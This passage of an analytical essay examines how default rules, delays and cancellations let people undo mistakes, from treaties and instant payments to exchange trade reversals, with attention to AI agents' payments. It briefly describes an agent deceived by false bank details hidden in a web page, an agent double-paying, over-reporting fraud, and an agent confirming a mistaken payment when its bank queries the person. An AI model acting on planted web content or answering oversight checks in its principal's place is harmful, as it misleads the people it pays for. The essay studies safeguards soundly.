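A treaty signature normally has the opposite default. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a representative's signature doesn't commit her state if the treaty provides for ratification or she signs subject to it. The state commits itself later by ratifying, often after its parliament has agreed. This differs from ratification in private agency law, which validates an act that the agent had no authority to perform. The treaty representative had authority to sign, and everyone knew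 that her state would still have to ratify.

A signature *ad referendum* is even more tentative. A diplomat might use one if a conference is about to end and she hasn't heard from her government. If her government confirms it, it becomes a full signature. The treaty may still require ratification after that, so her government can have two chances to reject it.

Signing has one immediate effect. Under Article 18 of the Convention, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it doesn't intend to join. For example, if a country signs a treaty to return a collection of paintings to another country, it doesn't have to hand them over before it ratifies, but it can't sell them to a private collector in the meantime. The duty has no fixed end date. In 2002, the United States ended its duty under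 the treaty creating the International Criminal Court by notifying the United Nations that it did not intend to become a party.

The best-known refusal to ratify, which predates the Convention, is the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles. President Wilson signed the treaty in June 1919, but the US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate rejected it in November, both with and without reservations. In March 1920 it voted 49 to 35 for a version with reservations, seven votes short. The United States never joined the League of Nations and made a separate peace with Germany in 1921.

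The refusal took nothing back legally, because the treaty had never bound the United States. But France had already relied on a related American signature. It had given up its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany in return for British and American promises to defend France against a German attack. The Senate never voted on the American promise, and the British promise depended on it, so France lost both. By then, France had already ratified the main treaty.

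### Who has to act, and who relies on the result

A default gives an advantage to whoever benefits from delay. Makena stayed on sale unless the FDA acted, so the agency had to assemble the evidence, hold a hearing and defend its decision against a company with strong reasons to delay. Wilson had to find the votes for the Treaty of Versailles, because without them the United States stayed out.

Reliance also builds faster when an approval is already in effect. Professional societies recommended Makena, insurers covered it, and patients in mid-course wanted to finish. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe a more dramatic case, Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA abruptly demanded that the company stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the agency let shipments resume for children who could still walk. People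 at least know not to rely yet on a signature awaiting ratification, though sometimes, as in France, they have little choice.

### A draft order at three in the afternoon

Suppose a restaurant owner's AI agent drafts tomorrow's fish order at 3pm and sends it to her phone for approval. The supplier's deadline is 5pm, but she is busy in the kitchen and doesn't look. Should the order lapse or go through?

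Suppose the agent gets the order right 95 per cent of the time. Without fish, she would lose $400 in sales, while a wrong order would cost her $150. Her silence costs an average of 0.95 × $400 = $380 if unanswered orders lapse, but only 0.05 × $150 = $7.50 if they stand, so the fish order should stand if she doesn't reply.

Now suppose the agent has drafted an order for a $6,000 oven that she can't return, and that waiting a day for it would cost her $10. Letting the order lapse costs $9.50 on average, whereas letting it stand costs $300. In general, a lapsing default is better when

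*pD* < (1 − *p*)*W*,

where *p* is the chance that the order is right, *D* is the cost of losing or delaying a right order, and *W* is the loss from a wrong one. Undo rights enter through *W*. If she could return the oven for $200, letting the order stand would cost only $10, and the two defaults would be about equally good.

An order that stands unless cancelled also needs a check, much as a drug approved early needs a confirmatory trial. Someone, preferably not the agent that placed the order, has to check it before the supplier's cancellation deadline. While an order awaits approval, the agent needs something like the interim duty on treaty signatories. If it has drafted a new broadband contract for its user to approve, it shouldn't cancel the old one in the meantime.

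Some systems for agents' payments already mix the two defaults. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a payment through if it passes eight checks, including a spending limit and a list of permitted recipients, and otherwise queues it for a human. The target is to block or escalate at most 5 per cent of legitimate requests, which could still mean 100 interruptions a day for an agent that makes 2,000 payments a day. Another standard, the Legal Context Protocol, halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026).

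### When nobody reads the requests

If the restaurant owner has ten minutes a day for approvals and needs 20 seconds for each, she can read 30. If her agent sends 200, the other 170 lapse or go through unread, depending on the default. More likely, she starts tapping "approve" without reading. Unread orders then go through even if the default is to let them lapse, and a seller can use the record of her agreeing to each one against her.

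Researchers call this approval fatigue, and most of the evidence on it comes from software developers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the company also commissioned an experiment that swapped one request per session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

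The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than developers who were. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands but let 116 through. Even so, a human check that misses six dangerous commands in seven is much too weak to be the main safeguard, and the true catch rate would have to be several times higher to change that.

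Independent work suggests the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure.

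People seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they review a single action. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of its agent's proposed plans, against 3 per cent of individual requests. Perhaps a plan contains more to disagree with, but plan approval seems worth trying with purchases. The restaurant owner could approve a weekly buying plan with a list of suppliers and a budget, and then see only the orders that depart from it. She would still risk getting orders that each fit the plan but add up to something she didn't want. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the related point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

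The requests that remain should tell her whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes. The oven order might read "$6,000, no returns" and the fish order "free to cancel until 5pm". *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) would use reversibility earlier, sorting actions by it and by possible damage to decide which ones go to a person at all.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how people's acceptance rates change as they tire and flagging low-quality approvals. If the owner approves 40 orders in a minute, the software could hold the expensive ones and ask her again in the morning. It could also occasionally insert a fake order, such as one for 500 kilos of cod, to check whether she is still reading them.

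## Delays and recalls added to instant payments

The restaurant owner who taps "approve" without reading may notice her mistake a minute later. Whether she can still stop the payment depends on how her agent pays. If the agent has her bank post a cheque to the wrong supplier, the supplier has to pay it in and her bank takes a day or more to honour it, so she has time to ring the bank and stop the cheque. If the agent makes an instant transfer, the supplier has the money before she notices the mistake.

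Slow clearing gave customers a chance to stop payments, an unintended side effect of the time banks needed to move paper around and settle with one another in batches. Sellers bore the risk, as Mr Caldwell did when he took a cheque for his Jaguar. With an instant transfer, he could have waited to see £965 arrive before he handed over the keys.

A payment is final once nobody can reverse it under the rules of the system that carried it. Instant systems make payments final within seconds, which helps both honest sellers and thieves. Brazil and Britain have since tried to restore some of the time these systems removed.

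### Brazil's return mechanism

Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in November 2020, delivers money in seconds, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026). In 2021 the central bank added a special return mechanism, which lets a recipient's bank take money back from the recipient's account without asking permission each time. Banks must include this power in their customer contracts.

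The main use is in fraud cases. The steps and deadlines below come from Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report the fraud and open a case | Payer and her bank | 80 days from the payment |
| Open the case once she has complained | Payer's bank | 10 minutes recommended, 30 minutes in 95% of cases |
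| Freeze the disputed amount | Recipients' banks | Immediately on notice |
| Decide whether the customer committed fraud | Recipients' banks | 7 days |
| Ask for the money back | Payer's bank | 72 hours |
| Return it | Each recipient's bank in turn | 6 hours each, in 99% of cases |

The whole process can take about 11 days from the complaint if four banks hold parts of the money. The freeze comes first because the thief will move the money quickly. The payer's bank must open a case before it assesses the claim or asks for a police report, and since October 2025 payers have been able to start a case themselves with a button in the bank's app. If the recipient's account holds too little, the recipient's bank freezes what is there and any money that arrives during its investigation.

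Even so, the mechanism recovered an average of only 9.3 per cent of the value payers contested in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Mecanismo Especial de Devolução (MED)*. Banks could freeze money only in the first account that received it, and thieves quickly spread it across others. Payers had 80 days to complain, but they could often recover their money only if the bank froze it before the thief moved it.

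The central bank responded with a procedure that follows stolen money beyond the first account. If a thief receives R$1,000 and sends R$600 to one accomplice and R$300 to another, the old procedure could reach only the R$100 left in the thief's account. Under the new one, a central directory traces the later transfers and notifies all three banks, which freeze what they can. If a bank decides that its customer did nothing wrong, it releases the customer's money, and the directory drops from the trace any later transfers it can no longer connect to the original fraud.

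If the thief spent the R$600 on a phone, the shop keeps the money because the mechanism protects third parties who received it in good faith. English law would likewise have protected anyone who bought the Jaguar in good faith before Caldwell rescinded the sale. Tracing can therefore help recover money passed along a chain of accomplices, but not money the thief has spent at an honest shop.

Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026) gives a phased timetable for the new procedure. Banks could use it from 26 November 2025 and had to use it from 2 February 2026, but at first it still covered only the original payment. The central bank scheduled tracing beyond the first account for 11 May. The 9.3 per cent figure predates this tracing, so it measures the problem that tracing is meant to solve.

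### Britain's four days and £85,000

Britain gives banks time to stop a suspicious transfer before it leaves. Suppose a fraudster emails a man in Leeds what appear to be his builder's bank details, and on Monday the man orders a £2,000 transfer to that account. Ordinarily his bank must get the money to the recipient's bank by the end of Tuesday, and it usually arrives almost at once over Faster Payments, Britain's main instant payment system.

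Since 30 October 2024, his bank has been able to hold the transfer until the end of Friday, the fourth business day after the order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British banks treat customers, sets out the rules in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). To hold the transfer, the bank must have reasonable grounds by the end of Tuesday to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also tell him about the delay and, normally, the reason for it. It may use the time only to contact him or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must pay as soon as it establishes that it should.

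Suspicion has to rest on facts. The FCA points out that even customers with very regular habits sometimes make odd payments, so an unusual payment is only a reason to ask questions.

If the transfer goes through and the builder turns out to be a fraudster, the man may get his money back under a separate rule. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers, very small businesses and small charities that a fraudster tricks into sending a domestic transfer. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. The recipient's bank pays half of the reimbursement, so if the man's bank waives the excess, he gets back his £2,000 and each bank pays £1,000.

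The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) introduced this rule for Faster Payments. PSR (2026) reported that victims recovered 88 per cent of the money in eligible claims, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. Banks closed 82 per cent of claims within five business days and rejected only 3 per cent because the customer had been too careless.

Only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims were eligible. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, also counted losses that the rule excludes, such as many payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. On that measure, banks repaid 65 per cent, up from 54 per cent before the rule. The rate ranged from 21 to 94 per cent across firms, partly because they record claims differently.

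Both British figures are far above Brazil's 9.3 per cent. British banks reimburse fraud victims with their own money, even if the stolen money is never found, whereas Brazilian victims mostly depend on what the banks can still find in the recipients' accounts. The higher British figures therefore don't show that British banks are better at catching thieves.

Making banks pay also gives them a reason to prevent the fraud. Frontier Economics found that the value of these scams was about 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Apart from reimbursement, the banks' extra costs were £44 million to £56 million. Frontier couldn't separate the rule's effect from other changes, and some fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. But losses fell most at the firms that had started with the worst fraud rates, as one would expect if the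 rule was working.

### When the agent errs and nobody lies

Now suppose the builder is genuine and the man's AI agent pays the builder's £2,000 invoice twice. The bank has no grounds to suspect fraud, so it can't use the extra days. The man has no claim for reimbursement either, because nobody deceived him. He has to ask the builder to return the second payment.

He would do no better in Brazil, where the return mechanism excludes payments to the wrong person, repeated payments to the same person and payments that the customer regrets. It covers a duplicate caused by the payer's bank, and the recipient's bank then has 48 hours to return whatever money is available in the recipient's account. A payment duplicated by a bug is therefore recoverable if the bug is in the bank's software, but not if it is in the customer's agent. The builder can still choose to send the money back, which Pix lets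 any recipient do for 90 days.

Brazil's rules for recurring payments come closest to covering an agent's mistake. A customer can authorise a company, such as her electricity supplier, to collect bills from her account within set terms. If her bank pays a bill that doesn't match those terms, it must refund her from its own money within 24 hours of her request, and nobody has to prove fraud. A bank could apply the same rule to an agent if it held a copy of the agent's limits and had to check each payment against them. The check would catch a £2,000 payment by an agent with a £500 limit, but it would miss a mistaken second payment of £200 to the right builder because that amount is within the limit.

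A fraudster might deceive the agent instead of the customer, perhaps by hiding false bank details in a web page. The British rule covers consumers who are tricked into sending a payment. If the customer was asleep when his agent paid, his bank could argue that nobody tricked him, and he could reply that tricking his agent counts as tricking him. Brazil's test should be easier for him to meet, because it depends on whether the recipient committed fraud and covers payments that the customer never confirmed with a password. He would probably qualify in Brazil but recover little. In Britain he might not qualify, but he would recover nearly everything if he did.

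An agent could also do harm by reporting fraud too eagerly. Pix allows only one fraud recovery per payment, and a recovery counts even if the payer's bank later cancels it. An agent that reports a late delivery as fraud and then withdraws the claim leaves its principal unable to start another recovery if the seller never delivers.

### Four weeks to rewrite a ledger

Banks can add delays and recalls because someone runs the payment system. A blockchain has no central bank to order a refund, but a program on it can include a delay. In 2016, such a delay gave the victims of a large theft time to respond.

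The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors had put in roughly a seventh of all the ether (Ethereum's currency) then in existence. They could leave by splitting off their share into a new fund with the same rules, but the program sent the ether before it recorded the withdrawal. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used their own contract to repeat the request many times during that gap, and moved about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million, into a new fund.

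The thief couldn't spend the stolen money yet, because every new fund had an opening period of about four weeks in which people could join but no money could leave. After that, a proposal to pay money out needed a further period for debate. The designers had meant these rules for investors, but the rules delayed the thief too.

Ethereum's developers first proposed a change that would have frozen the ether, but abandoned it when researchers found that attackers could exploit it to clog the network. They wrote a version of Ethereum's software with a one-off exception to its rules, which at a chosen block would move the DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could withdraw their money. Each person who ran a computer on the network decided whether to install this version, and most of the computing power that added new blocks switched over. The change took effect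 on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. The opening period had ended by then, but the attacker still hadn't been able to take the ether out.

A minority refused, arguing that if a majority could rewrite the ledger for a good reason, it could also do so for a bad one. They kept running the old software, which left the theft in place, and their version became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had held ether before the split now had coins on both ledgers, and the attacker kept the stolen coins on the old one.

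The reversal was fairly clean because the attacker hadn't yet passed the ether on to anyone else. If the attacker had sold it to thousands of buyers, refunding the investors would have meant taking it from people who had paid for it. It also helped that the theft was enormous and public, and that thousands of people with money at stake watched the fund for the whole month. A principal whose agent sends $400 to the wrong address can't expect the whole Ethereum network to install new software to reverse the payment.

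### Sixty-four blocks

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a much shorter delay into an agent's own permissions. It describes a system for identifying AI agents and tying each one to a responsible person. The agent acts through a smart-contract wallet, which checks that the owner has authorised the action and hasn't revoked that authority.

A revocation takes time to become final. If an owner revokes her agent's authority while a trade is pending, whoever orders the transactions could put the trade first. The proposal therefore delays large trades so that the revocation can take effect first.

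In the worked example, Alice lets her trading agent make trades of up to $50,000. Any trade above $10,000 has to wait 64 blocks, or nearly 13 minutes at 12 seconds per block. A transaction becomes final after about 20 blocks, or four minutes.

| Block | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0:00 | The agent submits a $50,000 trade |
| 5 | 1:00 | Alice submits her revocation |
| 25 | 5:00 | The revocation is final |
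| 64 | 12:48 | The wallet checks the agent's authority, finds none and rejects the trade |

If Alice revokes at block 50 instead, her revocation becomes final at block 70, and the trade can already have gone through at block 64. In general, a revocation sent *r* blocks after the trade is sure to arrive in time only if

*r* + *λ* < *Δ*,

where *λ* is the longest time to finality and *Δ* is the wait. Here *r* must be less than 64 − 20 = 44 blocks, which gives Alice a little under nine minutes. The proof in the paper treats any revocation sent during the full 64 blocks as being in time. That doesn't follow from its assumptions, and the paper's own remarks on block 50 contradict it.

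The guarantee holds only if more than two-thirds of the computers that maintain the blockchain work correctly and honestly, so that they agree on a single history. The order of events depends on when transactions become final, and each transaction must become final within *λ*. Alice's signature must be impossible to forge, and the wallet must always check her permission at the moment of the trade.

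The limit on *λ* looks the weakest, because the attacker in the same example can intercept and delay messages. If he delayed Alice's revocation by 40 blocks, it would become final at block 65, one block too late.

Two features of the design also limit its use against ordinary mistakes. Revoking cancels all of the agent's authority to trade, so Alice can't stop one bad trade without also stopping the good ones that are waiting. And the delay applies only to trades above $10,000, so if the agent splits its $50,000 order into five equal parts, perhaps just to get a better price, none of the parts is delayed.

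### Who is watching?

Alice revokes one minute after the trade because she has already received an unrelated alert that the agent is responding in 280 milliseconds instead of its usual 200. The slowdown suggests that somebody has swapped the model. If the agent had only misread her instructions, it would have responded at its normal speed and triggered no alert, and she would have had to spot the trade herself within nine minutes.

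A longer wait would help, but it has to cover the time she is away from her screen. It would have to exceed 320 blocks to give her an hour to react, and 2,420 blocks to let her sleep for eight hours, by which time the price would be too old for most trades to be worth making.

In Britain the bank watches for suspicious payments, which is sensible because a deceived customer often can't. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening. But the bank is looking for fraud, and an agent's mistaken payment to an honest builder looks like any other bill. If the bank does get suspicious and messages the payer, the payer's agent may read the message instead. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably confirm that the payment is genuine. The bank needs a way to reach the person, such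 as a phone call.

### What honest payers lose

Most delayed payments will be legitimate. When the British government planned its four-day rule, it estimated that between 0.04 and 0.24 per cent of payments raise a fraud alert, with a best guess of 0.12 per cent, according to the independent Regulatory Policy Committee's review, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). At that rate, an agent that makes 2,000 payments a day would raise two or three alerts daily, though not every alert leads to a delay. It might raise more if its payment patterns look unusual to software trained on human payments.

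The bank must cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment. Payment firms told the FCA that a merchant who hasn't received the money may assume the buyer cancelled and keep the goods, only for the payment to arrive days later. An AI agent could make this worse if it mistakes a delayed payment for a failed one and buys from a second merchant, because its principal then pays twice.

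Brazil's procedure puts more of the burden on honest recipients. Because the payer's bank opens a case before checking the claim, a shop can lose the use of its money for up to seven days while its own bank investigates. That burden may be justified as a way to catch thieves, but it would grow quickly if customers' agents filed thousands of doubtful claims.

Whether a delay is worth it for mistakes depends on four things. It pays if

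*pqL* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that a payment is wrong, *q* is the chance that somebody notices in time, *L* is the loss this would prevent, and *c* is the average cost of waiting.

In an invented example, one in 1,000 of Alice's $50,000 trades is a mistake that would cost her $5,000, and she has a one in five chance of catching it within nine minutes. The delay saves her an average of $1 per trade, but if waiting 13 minutes worsens her price by 0.05 per cent, it costs her $25.

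Suppose one in 1,000 invoices for $5,000 is wrong, the whole amount is at stake, and a bookkeeper who checks pending payments every morning catches half the mistakes. Delaying each payment by a day saves $2.50 on average and costs about 70 cents in interest at 5 per cent if the payer has to compensate the supplier for the delay. If the invoice isn't due for two weeks, waiting costs the payer nothing. The agent can schedule the payment for the due date, which gives the bookkeeper two weeks to find any mistake.

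## Cancelled trades on electronic exchanges

The bookkeeper can take two weeks over the invoice because the amount will still be $5,000. A share price can change within a second, and the seller may already have made another trade that depends on the first. Exchanges still cancel some trades, and they have probably been undoing the mistakes of fast automated traders for longer than anyone else. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, and its predecessor have amended their rule on erroneous trades more than 30 times since 1990.

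### Between the trade and the settlement

Suppose an investor's AI agent buys 1,000 shares at $40 on a Monday morning. The trade binds her at once, but the shares and the money don't change hands until settlement on Tuesday. Before American markets moved to one-day settlement on 28 May 2024, she would have waited until Wednesday.

During the gap, a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so that it can net their trades against each other. If a broker's customers buy 10,000 shares at $50 and sell 9,000 at $50.10, the broker pays $49,100 and receives 1,000 shares, instead of paying $500,000 and collecting $450,900.

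Firms also use the gap to correct their records. A broker may have booked the purchase to the wrong client, or written down 10,000 shares where the fund manager has 1,000. DTCC, the company that clears and settles most American share trades, reports in its *T+1 After Action Report* (2024) that firms now agree the details of nearly 95 per cent of transactions by 9pm on the day of the trade.

None of this gives either side a right to cancel. Repairs correct the records to match the trade, so they don't help if the agent bought the wrong company's shares. The investor can sell the shares, which is a compensating action, but must bear any fall in the price. About 2 per cent of deliveries in the main netting system fail on the due date, and the seller still owes the shares.

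A shorter gap therefore gives firms less time to find cash, borrow shares and fix paperwork, but it doesn't take away time to change their minds, because they never had any. In return, the clearing house runs less risk that a firm will collapse while it still owes money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, gave this reason for an earlier cut from three days to two, which it expected to mean fewer unsettled trades and shorter exposure to them (SEC, 2017). After the 2024 change, the collateral that firms kept at the clearing house fell by 23 per cent, from an average of $12.8 billion to $9.8 billion.

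The European Union will follow with one-day settlement from 11 October 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Securities settlement in the EU and central securities depositories (CSDs)*. An official British taskforce has recommended the same date, The TRADE's *UK confirms October 2027 alignment with EU and Switzerland for T+1 transition* reported. In March 2026 the British, EU and Swiss planning groups published a joint testing plan. DTCC argues against moving to same-day settlement, which it says would require "a fundamental reinvention" of how firms process trades.

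### How an exchange cancels a trade

The power to cancel comes from a separate set of rules. American exchanges each have one, and FINRA has a similar rule for trades in listed shares that take place off the exchanges. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* starts from a reference price, usually the last sale immediately before the disputed one. A trade is clearly erroneous if its price is too far from that:

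| Reference price or event | Threshold in normal hours, for stocks without price bands | Threshold outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

A member firm normally has 30 minutes after a trade to ask the exchange to review it, and an investor has to ask through her broker. An exchange official decides, and the side that loses can usually appeal to a panel. FINRA officers mostly act without a request, generally within 30 minutes of learning about the trade and at the latest before trading starts the next day.

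Say the investor's agent is still trading at 5:30pm, after the market's normal close. The last sale was at $40, but few people are offering shares, and the agent buys 1,000 at $46 each. That price is 15 per cent above the last sale, and the threshold is 10 per cent. If her broker files by 6pm, an official will probably cancel the trade and save her $6,000.

If the agent had paid $43.90, which is 9.75 per cent away, the trade would have stood and she would have overpaid by $3,900. The trade would also have stood if the agent had bought 10,000 shares instead of 1,000, at $40.10. Officials can consider other evidence, such as a system malfunction or fresh news about the company, but the thresholds measure only price, so they don't catch an order for the wrong quantity or the wrong company.

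The settlement date does limit one kind of cancellation. Occasionally everyone trades a stock on the same wrong information about how many shares exist. FINRA's officers can then cancel the whole series of trades, except those that have reached settlement. Under the current one-day settlement, if the officers discover on Tuesday that the price has been wrong since Monday morning, they can't cancel Monday's trades because those settle on Tuesday. Under two-day settlement, they could have cancelled them.

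### Sixty per cent, chosen afterwards

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some fell much further. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, went from nearly $40 to one cent and back within seconds.

On May 6, 2010, Accenture shares traded for a cent, though nobody had decided they were worth so little. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators, describes "stub quotes", absurdly low bids that dealers posted to satisfy a duty to quote a price and never expected anyone to accept. Once the serious bids had gone, automated orders to sell at any price were filled at the stub prices.

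Exchanges and FINRA cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, all at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price at or before 2:40pm. At those earlier prices, the shares involved were worth $212.4 million. Officials chose the 60 per cent threshold only after the crash. For ordinary errors in one or a few securities, they typically used 10 to 20 per cent.

Under this cutoff, someone who had sold 100 shares of a $40 stock at $15.50 got them back, while someone who had sold at $16.50 lost $2,350. In exchange-traded funds alone (funds whose units trade like shares), officials let stand 8,054 trades made between 2:40 and 3pm at 20 to 60 per cent below the earlier price.

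The cancellations also cost buyers money, including some who had not simply been waiting for prices to collapse. Suppose a dealer bought 1,000 units of a fund at $15 on one exchange and immediately sold 1,000 at $30 on another, making $15,000 and helping to bring the two prices together. The fund had traded at $40 before the crash. Officials cancelled her purchase, which was 62.5 per cent below that price, but not her sale, which was only 25 per cent below it. She now owed 1,000 units that she didn't have. By the time she learned of the cancellation, the price was back at $40, and buying the units cost her $10,000 more than she had received for them.

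The cancellations presumably helped many professional sellers as well as small investors. Short sales, in which the seller sells borrowed shares, made up 42 per cent of the cancelled trades and about three-quarters of those at under five cents.

### Knight's forty-five minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, did not get the same relief two years later. On 1 August 2012, one of the eight servers that sent out its customers' orders was running old code because of a technician's oversight. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, while processing 212 small customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and made over four million trades in 154 stocks.

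Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to undo the change. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old code to run there too. When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million closing these positions, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the error.

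Most of the trades stood, because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 per cent, the published threshold for an event involving 20 or more securities. In most of the other stocks, Knight had bought slightly too high and sold slightly too low, four million times. Its total loss was about 7 per cent of the combined value of its two unwanted positions. A test that checks each price separately could hardly detect a mistake made up of so many small losses, and an AI agent stuck in a loop would probably make the same kind of mistake.

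I think whether that was fair to Knight depends on who else would have lost money. The firms on the other side had sold Knight real shares and bought real ones from it. Many must have traded again within seconds, so cancelling everything would have left thousands of them in the position of the dealer with the exchange-traded fund. Instead, Knight bore the loss it had caused. It needed a $400 million rescue within the week and merged with a rival the next year.

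WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error. Nobody acted on them because the firm hadn't set them up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

### A morning of nickel trading

The London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled far more, using a much less definite test. Early on 8 March 2022, the price of nickel doubled within a few hours to more than $100,000 a tonne. The exchange suspended trading at 8:15am and then cancelled every nickel trade from that morning, worth about $12 billion in all, according to Stephenson Harwood's *London Metal Exchange wins High Court ruling over cancelled nickel trades*. The cancellation covered trades at sensible prices as well as those at extreme ones.

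The LME was worried about its clearing house because traders who had bet on lower prices faced demands for almost $20 billion in extra collateral. If several firms had failed to pay, their defaults could have spread to others. The LME reversed the trades to protect the market as a whole, not to correct a typing error.

The cancellations hurt traders who had sold near the top. The hedge fund Elliott put its lost profits at $456 million and sued, and the trading firm Jane Street sued too. Traders who had sold nickel futures as a hedge could also be left with losses on the position they were hedging. If a dealer had bought 100 tonnes of nickel from a producer at $60,000 a tonne that morning and sold the same amount on the exchange at $61,000, she expected to make $100,000. The LME cancelled her sale but had no power over her purchase. If she could then sell the metal only at the previous day's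 closing price of about $48,000, she lost $1.2 million.

The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. City A.M.'s *Elliott's appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* quotes the appeal court's finding that the exchange "was legally required to ensure that it had the power to cancel" after an extreme price movement in a short period. The court accepted that Elliott's agreed trades counted as property under human rights law. But Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that this property was always subject to the exchange's power to cancel, so cancelling the trades didn't infringe Elliott's rights.

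Elliott could not simply sue for damages either. The LME has statutory immunity when performing its regulatory functions, except from human rights claims, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024). Unlike a bank that wrongly reverses a card payment, an exchange that cancels $12 billion of trades mostly does not have to answer to its customers, which is a good reason to want its cancellation thresholds in writing beforehand.

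### The case for leaving trades final

*London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) quotes Jane Street's argument that traders "should have confidence that trades entered in good faith are respected". There is a more practical argument behind this apparent plea for fairness.

Go back to the dealer who bought the fund at $15 and sold it at $30. If both trades stand she makes $15,000, and if officials cancel the purchase she loses $10,000. With a chance *p* of cancellation, the pair of trades is worth making only if

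(1 − *p*) × $15,000 > *p* × $10,000,

which means *p* below 60 per cent. A dealer who fears worse odds will stay out. But a market in free fall needs precisely these buyers, so the prospect of cancellation can deepen the crash that leads to it.

Some evidence suggests that dealers did think this way in 2010. Several firms' automated systems shut themselves down during the crash, and their traders had to decide whether to restart. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they considered "the potential for trades to be broken". Their other considerations included their losses and the chance that the prices they saw were wrong, so nobody can say how many buyers the risk of cancellation kept away.

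A threshold that everyone knows in advance removes much of this problem. If the dealer had known that officials would let any trade less than 60 per cent away stand, she could have bid $16.50 and relied on it, and the seller would have got a slightly better price too. CME, the Chicago futures exchange, already had a similar rule, a "no bust" range around the price of its main share-index future within which traders could expect their trades to stand.

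Finality also gives traders a reason to be careful. If they could cancel their mistakes, they would wait to see which way the price moved before deciding, which is why the EU's withdrawal right excludes market-priced purchases. Knight's $460 million loss probably persuaded many firms to check their servers.

Exchanges still have reason to cancel some trades. Few people want a pensioner to sell $4,000 of Accenture shares for a dollar because of a bid that the buyer never meant seriously. Contract law offers a remedy for absurd prices, but a lawsuit takes years and an exchange can act the same day. The nickel case is harder to judge. Leaving those trades final might have bankrupted firms that had nothing to do with that morning's trading, and the judges gave the exchange's view of that danger a lot of weight. But cancelling the trades helped those who had bet wrongly and took money from people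 who had followed the rules.

### Stopping the trade before it happens

Since 2010, American regulators have tried to reduce the need to cancel trades. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* describes the first steps, which were trading pauses for individual stocks, new cancellation rules and a November 2010 rule requiring brokers to have risk controls that apply before orders reach the market.

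Limit Up-Limit Down, the system that replaced the first pauses, puts a moving band around each stock's price. For large companies the band is usually 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, no trade can take place below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at an edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes so that other buyers or sellers can come in.

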